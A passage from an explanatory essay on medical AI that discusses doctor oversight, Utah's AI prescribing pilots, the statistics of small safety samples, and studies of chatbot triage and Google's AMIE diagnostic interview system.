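The second step fits several of the trials in the previous section, where doctors with AI scored below the AI alone. The NOHARM study is an exception, because combining the doctors' plans with the AI's recommendations would have beaten either alone. The *JAMA* argument is therefore strongest against giving doctors a veto, where they can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Doctors could still contribute in some other role.

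Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, takes the opposite view in his book *A Giant Leap*. According to the *JAMA* article, he expects physicians aided by AI to provide the highest tier of care, and AI alone to provide medicine's "economy class". Both sides may be right about different patients. Ruth needed a doctor to notice her confusion, but it is harder to see what a doctor adds when a man with stable blood pressure needs another 90 days of the same tablet.

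Wachter's image also implies that if AI alone turns out to be worse, poorer patients will probably be the ones who get it. But many of them now wait weeks for a doctor or see none, so for them the fair comparison is between AI and no care. A mediocre system could still improve care in a rural county without a physician, though that would be a poor reason to use it in a city hospital.

The American Medical Association rejects the whole proposal. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians have to stay in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would not, but the example is a little unfair because chest pain calls for hands-on care, a heart tracing and possibly a catheter, while the *JAMA* argument covers only cognitive tasks. Whyte makes a better point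 when he doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The framework that his association published that week gives doctors the job of balancing competing risks against a patient's own goals. This supports having a doctor in conversations like the earlier one about blood thinners, but it does not show that a doctor must countersign every scan reading.

Emanuel himself accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down. Doctors who have done nothing but approve AI outputs for five years may struggle to diagnose patients without AI.

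### Approval in name only

The approval rule also has critics who don't claim that AI is better than doctors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

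A clinician can approve the software's output with a click, but overriding it takes time and makes her personally responsible for the risk. She may therefore order a biopsy it recommends even when she is confident the patient doesn't need one. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that requiring approval of every output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to clinicians, who are already short of time and often cannot see how the software reached its answer.

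A lack of time alone can make approval meaningless. Suppose a doctor must approve 120 AI recommendations in an hour. She has 30 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a wrong name or an absurd dose but not to read the patient's history. If she spends five minutes on each, she can review them properly, but she will need ten hours and the AI will have saved the clinic little. Managers who want to save time and still have a doctor sign off will be tempted to accept the 30-second review.

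The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises a related argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. He cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its makers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor who looks at one X-ray at a time is unlikely to discover this. To find the fault, someone has to compare results across many patients and sites, which is work for a regulator or an audit team.

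In the short term, Price would give reviewing clinicians a narrow, well-defined job, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI on the assumption that nobody competent is checking its output. A tool that performs well beside an expert radiologist may do badly in a clinic that has none, and those clinics stand to gain the most from it. After release, experts would audit random samples of the AI's output.

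Price's and Emanuel's arguments both lead to less review by clinicians, but for different reasons. Emanuel thinks the machine will be too accurate for doctors to improve on its results, while Price thinks doctors are unreliable checkers whether the machine is good or bad. If only Price is right, removing the reviewer does not make a bad system safer, and makers have to prove their systems are safe without relying on clinician review.

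### An eye test that needs no doctor's reading

Price's approach has a working precedent. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

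Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the test, and his colleagues tried it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with brief training took the photographs, as they would in normal use. Compared with expert readings of more detailed images, the test had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. Before the trial, the researchers had set minimum values that the test had to beat on both measures.

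The test still missed about one case in eight. That was tolerable because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, retinopathy usually develops slowly, and a patient with a negative result is due for another test within a year. The software also checked for only one disease, using one kind of image, and there was an agreed way to verify its results. Ruth's fever had dozens of possible causes, and a mistake about it could have killed her within a day. The eye test shows that a regulator can approve autonomous diagnosis on good evidence, but autonomous diagnosis in an emergency department would need its own evidence.

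### How Utah withdraws oversight in stages

Utah is trying a more gradual method. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with the state's licensing division, can suspend a rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend the suspension up to twice. In return, the company must adopt safeguards and report monthly. Several companies have used this arrangement to let AI prescribe. In each case, doctors first check every prescription before it goes out, then every one afterwards, and finally only a sample.

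These pilots test prescribing within narrow limits. They do not test open-ended diagnosis, and they exclude emergencies and unstable patients, so Ruth could not have used any of them for her fever.

The first company was Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. She then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If her answers fall within the software's guidelines, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

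Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the stages. Doctors were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions on its own, and the office must approve each move to the second stage. The change matters because the original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients could have meant one or two renewals of each.

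| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common long-term medicines | Renewing some psychiatric medicines | Grading acne and prescribing creams or gels |
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
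| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | Measured, but the agreement sets no pass mark | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

The figures for Legion come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A hard stop is a rule that forces the software to halt and hand the case to a person.

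### What Doctronic's first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results that Utah published. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

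Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a doctor wanted to look into further, and would have sent about nine to a doctor unnecessarily. Doctors and the AI agreed on roughly 85 of the 100. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate on renewals would fall short of the standards for both Legion (98%) and Nolla (95%), though the companies may not count disagreements in the same way.

The state's own documents are consistent with this picture. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reported that the system was generally overcautious and that reviewers agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. The second finding makes the 91% look better. If two doctors often disagree about the same file, a 98% target may measure how lenient the reviewers are. In its online account of the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the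 office also reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analyses rated the system's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Agreement is a limited measure because the reviewers judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer would probably not have known about it either, and both would have made the same mistake. The reviewers could also see the AI's recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. A stricter test would have a second doctor interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

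The evidence before launch was weaker still. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which covered new complaints rather than prescription renewals. Yet one founder told reporters that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The article also reports that the company has malpractice insurance covering the AI.

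### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after patients could use it. Its members argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, interactions and doses that no longer suit the patient. Without that check, a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

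Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose safe dose can depend on the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A patient whose kidneys have got worse since her last blood test may feel well and answer every question honestly. The software asks whether she has had the appropriate tests, but a doctor with her full record could look at the result. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) in May, the office considered whether to require access to patients' records. The slides for the board list better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

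Officials refused the suspension the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal, and the board's role was advisory. They promised to move to the next stage only if the first proved safe, and invited the board to examine the data.

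This was a reasonable defence of the first stage, but the board's objection matters most for the later ones, when nobody reassesses the patient before the drug goes out. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also warned in a letter that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe and effective. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Its first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

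The supporters' case is about access to care. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the pilot as affordable care that doctors are trying to slow down. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have areas short of primary care doctors. Patients also come to harm when they run out of blood pressure tablets because nobody has signed a renewal, and the board didn't weigh that risk in its letter.

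### From renewing a drug to choosing one

Whyte told *The Wall Street Journal* in June that he feared a slippery slope from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. By October Utah had authorised a program that comes closer to diagnosis. Patients of Nolla Health photograph their faces and answer questions about their medical history, and the software grades their acne, chooses a treatment and sends a prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) calls it the first such program in any state.

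The AI can choose among only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and may not prescribe pills. The medicines' likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The AI must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

Nolla began on 5 October. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past that stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100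 patients. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

The state also seems to have learned from the quarrel over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. There is already pressure to widen the program. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company was exploring birth control. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Whyte was right that the program would not stop at renewals, although each step so far has needed a separate agreement.

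### What a few hundred patients can show

Suppose Nolla treats its first 100 patients and none comes to serious harm. That sounds reassuring, but a dangerous system could easily have the same record. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

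| Patients with no serious harm | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If Nolla's two early stages ended with 500 patients and no serious injuries, the true rate could still be 60 serious injuries in every 10,000 patients. Nobody expects acne cream to injure that many people, but that confidence comes mostly from decades of experience with the creams rather than from the pilot. A company that wanted to remove doctors from sepsis diagnosis would have no such experience to rely on, so 500 patients would be far too few.

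The rule also wrongly assumes that the first-stage sample shows what the AI does by itself. A doctor stops the dangerous prescriptions in that stage before they can hurt anyone, so the state should count those that would have caused serious harm if no doctor had stepped in. It also needs to learn of injuries that appear late or that the patient reports only to another hospital. If the company updates the software, the old sample is weaker evidence about the new version. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this "scope creep", because vendors may change a tool substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

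Requiring a minimum level of agreement with doctors has the same weakness. An AI that doctors disagree with on 10% of all cases would have about a 6% chance of reaching at least 95% agreement on a random sample of 100.

Monthly sampling catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a system issues 2,000 prescriptions a month, two of them dangerous, and a doctor checks a random 10%, there is an 81% chance that she sees neither dangerous prescription that month. Over a year she will probably see at least one of the 24, but most of the others will have gone out unchecked. Reviewers would do better to choose some cases deliberately, such as those involving older patients, riskier drugs or newly reported symptoms, while keeping a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

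### Licensing AI like a clinician

Doctors also start under close supervision and later work alone, and several proposals would have AI follow a similar path. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI in *JAMA* in May 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI will do better with a doctor or without one, so licensing can evidently appeal to people on both sides of that question. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told ABC News that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to a nonhuman. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

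Utah's slides for the board outline how a licence might work. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it as it does doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and the FDA has suggested assessing some AI devices the way examiners assess physicians.

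The comparison with doctors is useful up to a point. Examiners test a new doctor on a small part of medicine and trust that someone who can manage pneumonia and heart failure will also recognise when a case is beyond her. An AI's abilities can be much more uneven, so a good score on one kind of case is weaker evidence that it will do well on another. A faulty AI can also repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, while a bad doctor harms only her own patients. But examiners can test an AI on 50,000 past cases in a week, which would be impossible with a doctor, and a regulator can withdraw it everywhere at once.

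A licence for AI should therefore cover particular tasks and a particular version of the software, and a substantial update should require another examination. For a problem like Ruth's, the residency could begin with the AI diagnosing patients without showing doctors the results, while doctors treated those patients as usual. Examiners would compare its diagnoses with what each illness turned out to be, paying most attention to the patients it would have sent home. They would check thousands of cases this way before the AI's advice affected any patient's care.

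## Is it safe for patients to consult AI before, or instead of, a doctor?

Consulting AI before a doctor is fairly safe for patients who will still seek care if they are worried. Using it instead of a doctor is riskier. Researchers have found chatbots rating some emergencies as less urgent than they were. In a large trial, members of the public often failed to get the right answer from software that could have given it.

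### Why patients ask a chatbot first

At nine in the evening, Ruth could have gone to an emergency department and waited for hours, or done nothing until morning. The chatbot was free and answered at once. It would also have kept answering her questions, which a busy doctor may not. A patient can ask it about an embarrassing symptom without telling anyone she knows, and decide later whether to tell her doctor, although the company that runs the chatbot still receives what she typed.

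These advantages attract many people. More than 40 million worldwide use ChatGPT for health questions, according to an OpenAI figure in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*.

Many of the questions patients ask chatbots carry little risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the American Academy of Family Physicians accepts that chatbots can help people translate medical jargon, think of possible causes for a symptom, summarise test results and prepare questions for an appointment. The doctor can usually correct a mistake in any of these at the visit. Ruth, however, asked whether she needed a doctor that night, and if the chatbot had wrongly told her to wait, there would have been no visit at which to correct it.

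### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested whether chatbots help people with this kind of decision. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to represent the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants imagined that they were the patient, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what they would do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

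Some participants consulted an LLM, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgement. The LLMs were a version of ChatGPT, Meta's Llama 3 and a model from Cohere, according to CADE Project's *Oxford study warns against relying on AI chatbots for health advice*.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to the trial report in *Nature Medicine*. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

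These results point to two separate problems. When given the whole scenario, the models could nearly always name the condition, so most failures to identify it with a chatbot's help arose in the conversation. But even with the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action little more than half the time, and no improvement in how people talk to chatbots would have fixed that.

### Where the answer got lost

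Bean and colleagues found trouble at several points between the patient's symptoms and the patient's decision.

1. **The user leaves something out.** Participants often did not know which facts the model needed. Ruth, for instance, might never mention her confusion.
2. **The wording changes the answer.** The models gave very different answers to slightly different questions. A person who calls a headache "terrible" may get different advice from one who says that it came on suddenly, though both have the same headache.
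3. **The answer mixes good and bad advice.** The models often gave several suggestions of uneven quality, and users struggled to tell which to believe.
4. **The user does something else.** Some people misunderstood the advice or ignored it, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

The result can be poor even if no single step goes very badly. Suppose 80% of users mention the facts that matter, the chatbot names the right condition in 80% of those conversations, and 60% of the users who see the right condition pick it out. Then only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%, of users would identify the right condition because of the chatbot. These figures are invented, but they show how a model that does almost perfectly when given a full description could help its users so little.

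The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. Real patients might do better because they can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover and have a stronger reason to get the answer right. But they may also be frightened or in pain, and they have to describe their symptoms without a doctor's clear written summary, which could make them do worse.

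The models date from 2024, and today's would probably do better on the same scenarios. Better models would not necessarily help users much with naming the condition, since the 2024 models already scored 94.9% on that when working alone. A chatbot that asks for the missing facts instead of waiting for the user to volunteer them might help.

Commentators drew fairly strong conclusions from the trial. A commentary on BJGP Life, a site for general practitioners, argued that for now LLMs are best used as secretaries and assistants, and need far more work before they can be a patient's first point of contact. David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, told AFP that people should trust only reliable sources such as the UK's National Health Service (NHS). This is sensible advice, but the trial showed only that people did no better with chatbots than with other sources, not that they make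 good decisions with those sources.

### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results, vital signs and a physical examination.

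The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, for a total of 960 responses. Between runs they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the right level using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes, the physicians accepted only one level, and the main results come from those.

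ChatGPT Health was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93.0% of responses when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, and in 76.9% when the patient needed one within two days. In emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) advised an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care.

ChatGPT Health also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses (65%). Some accounts give a different figure, perhaps because the paper's abstract puts 35% beside the word "failures", although 35% is the share it got right. Most of the over-triaged responses recommended a routine appointment, which was one level too high, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

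Given symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95.3% of its responses, compared with 34.4% when it also had test results and examination findings. Few people at home have such findings, so the higher figure is closer to what a patient with a sore throat would experience. The extra information did not help with emergencies, which were under-triaged in 56.2% of responses with it and 46.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

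The misleading opinions mattered only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two levels. They raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the new advice was still acceptable. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable one. The difference in under-triage between Black and white patients could have been as large as about 8 percentage points in one direction or 14 in the other.

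The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it added normal blood results, which do not show how much danger he is in. In a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four, and it was more reliable for a patient without a method in mind than for patients who had one. Users cannot allow for this fault, because nothing on the screen indicates that the banner is missing.

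### How much the 52% proves

The 64 emergency responses came from just two illnesses. One was an asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, so the 52% mostly reflects repeated failure on the asthma case.

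In a supplementary test, the same researchers tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. It under-triaged in none of its 128 responses. If the researchers had counted all six illnesses together, the under-triage rate would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither figure measures how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose which illnesses to include.

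The asthma failures are still worrying. ChatGPT Health described the man's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it recognises classic emergencies but does badly when the danger is that an illness will get worse. They did not test whether this weakness extends to other illnesses. If it does, it could affect someone like Ruth, whose infection had not yet made her look very ill.

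OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A disclaimer barely affects whether the advice is safe, because people will ask about chest pain regardless.

In ordinary use, a chatbot might tell an asthmatic to see a doctor tomorrow but to call an ambulance if he cannot finish a sentence. That advice could save him, but the test could not record it because it allowed only one level of urgency per answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also argue that their vignettes were easier than real life because the information was clean and complete. They are probably right about the information, but it doesn't follow that the test as a whole was easier. An open conversation could produce safer advice, or vaguer advice that a worried reader takes as permission to wait. Either way, ChatGPT Health failed to recognise this asthma attack as an emergency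 even though it had the facts it needed.

### Symptom checkers and newer chatbots

Symptom checkers, the older form of patient-held AI, avoid part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. Patients answer a series of questions, so they don't have to know in advance which facts matter. A fever questionnaire, for example, can include a question about confusion for every patient.

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study, tested two symptom checkers and two versions of ChatGPT on data from 37 emergency department patients. The study counted advice as unsafe if it was less cautious than emergency physicians thought it should be. Ada, a symptom checker, gave unsafe advice for 14% of patients, compared with 19% for WebMD's checker, 22% for ChatGPT running GPT-4 and 41% for the older GPT-3.5. Ada's rate was lower partly because its advice was more cautious. Its advice was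 too cautious for about 24% of patients, compared with 3% for GPT-4, so a hospital that set its own threshold might reasonably prefer either Ada or GPT-4.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British study, tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the NHS's online symptom checker, NHS 111, on written patient cases, and the results favoured the chatbots. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, including a case of sepsis. NHS 111 missed one, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse. The nurse might well have caught the mistake, and a patient using a chatbot would not have had a nurse to check the advice. Both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while NHS 111 got all the non-emergencies right.

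*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer general chatbots in the area where ChatGPT Health did worst, using patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. Of 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Over-triage across all questions was between 5% and 7%. The products and questions differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, but the results suggest that an under-triage rate of 52% is not typical of current chatbots and that the choice of chatbot matters.

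| Test | Tool | Cases rated less urgent than they were |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* | Ada | 5 of 37 |
| | WebMD | 7 of 37 |
| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 15 of 37 |
| | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 8 of 37 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, two main emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, emergencies | NHS 111 online | 1 of 5 |
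| | ChatGPT | 0 of 5 |
| | Gemini | 0 of 5 |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, high-risk questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 |
| | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 |

The table cannot be used to rank tools from different studies because their cases differ too much. Within each study, it shows how much the result depends on the tool or the illness.

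Chatbots can also give unsafe advice on matters other than urgency. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions asking for advice about general medicine, women's health and the care of children. Physicians judged the 888 answers and found that between 5% and 13% were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The physicians were looking for failures, so the rate for everyday questions may be lower. But a parent who asks how to treat a baby's fever has no other answers to compare, and an unsafe answer can be as well written as a safe one.

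### Before a doctor, or instead of one

None of these studies tracked what happened to sick people after they used a chatbot at home. Judging whether a chatbot makes patients safer also requires knowing what they would have done without it.

Suppose that 20 people have an emergency this evening. Without advice, 12 would go to hospital and eight would stay at home. Instead, all 20 ask a chatbot that tells 75% of people with emergencies to go, and they all follow its advice. If it is wrong equally often in both groups, nine of the 12 still go, and so do six of the eight. The hospital now sees 15 of the 20 instead of 12, but three people who would have gone stay at home because of the chatbot.

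The patients could do better by using the chatbot in one direction only. They would go to hospital if it told them to, but would never let it talk them out of going. All 12 would then go, along with six of the other eight, for a total of 18. More generally, if a share *g* of people with an emergency would go anyway, and the chatbot tells a share *s* to go, obeying it in everything sends *s* of them to hospital. Using it in one direction sends

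*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*,

which is never lower than either *g* or *s*.

The formula also implies that using a chatbot instead of a doctor is riskier for people with good access to doctors. If nearly everyone with an emergency would go to hospital anyway, *g* is close to 1, and always following the chatbot's advice can only make things worse unless the chatbot is almost perfect. If hardly anyone would go, because the hospital is far away or they cannot afford it, even a mediocre chatbot may bring in people who would have stayed at home. People with poor access may therefore gain more, provided they can act on the advice.

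The rule that a chatbot may persuade patients to see a doctor, but never to stay away, leads to more false alarms. In the Mount Sinai test, most of these would have led to a routine appointment. One unnecessary appointment is a minor inconvenience for a patient, but millions could lengthen the waiting times that lead people to use chatbots. The rule is also hard to follow, because a patient who is unsure whether to go may never know that she would have gone if the chatbot had not reassured her.

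Ruth was right to ask the chatbot, and if it had told her to go to hospital that night, she should have gone. If it had told her to rest and drink water, she should have given that advice much less weight, particularly if she had not mentioned her confusion. Calling her daughter might have helped more, since her daughter could have heard that something was wrong.

### When the doctor receives the conversation

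A clinic can reduce some of these risks by having patients talk to the chatbot first and the doctor read the conversation afterward. Patients then don't have to rely on the chatbot alone, and the doctor can start with a fuller history than a short appointment usually allows.

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, tested this arrangement between April and November 2025. They used AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM with instructions for conducting a medical interview, which Google had previously tested with actors. *The Lancet* published the study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026.

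Patients with an urgent but non-emergency appointment exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about the main complaint, then chose further questions based on the diagnoses under consideration and the information still missing. It then summarised the patient's answers so that the patient could correct mistakes, and offered a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor a transcript and a summary. This design could reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial, because the software asks for the missing facts, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

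A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. She had to stop the conversation if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed by the AI, might come to clinical harm, or asked to stop. After each conversation, she talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

One hundred patients finished a conversation with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, and 98 of them also had their appointment. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They caught one hallucination (something the AI made up) and gave clinical clarification in five other cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. An earlier version of the paper described AMIE mistakenly placing a patient's past surgery in the future. In another case, the supervising physician explained when the patient should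 seek emergency care.

None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped for safety, which is encouraging, but by the rule of three the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients were also low-risk, because clinic staff had already removed anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Nobody in the study needed to go from AMIE to an emergency department, so the study gives no evidence on whether AMIE would have sent Ruth there. The Mount Sinai test suggests that emergency referral is the decision to worry about most.

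The participants also had to speak English and use a laptop or desktop computer, and the researchers paid them $25 to $50. About half were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines, and these are often the patients whose full history a doctor most needs.

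### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians used the patient's record to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 75% of patients and at the top for 56%.

The 90% is impressive for software that could not examine patients or read their records. It is less useful to a patient at home, because a list of seven diagnoses that includes the right one also includes six others. One doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. Doctors also consider many unlikely diagnoses, but they usually choose which ones to mention.

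Also, no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the reviewers relied heavily on the treating doctor's conclusion. That doctor may already have read AMIE's list. If it influenced her, AMIE would get credit for agreeing with a diagnosis it had helped produce. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, although the difference could be chance.

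The researchers also asked physicians to compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the treating doctors, without telling them which were which. The physicians found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors had an advantage because they had met the patients and could read AMIE's transcript. The researchers shortened AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses to match the doctors', so the physicians could not mark AMIE down for the extra possibilities that patients saw.

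### What the doctors did with the transcripts

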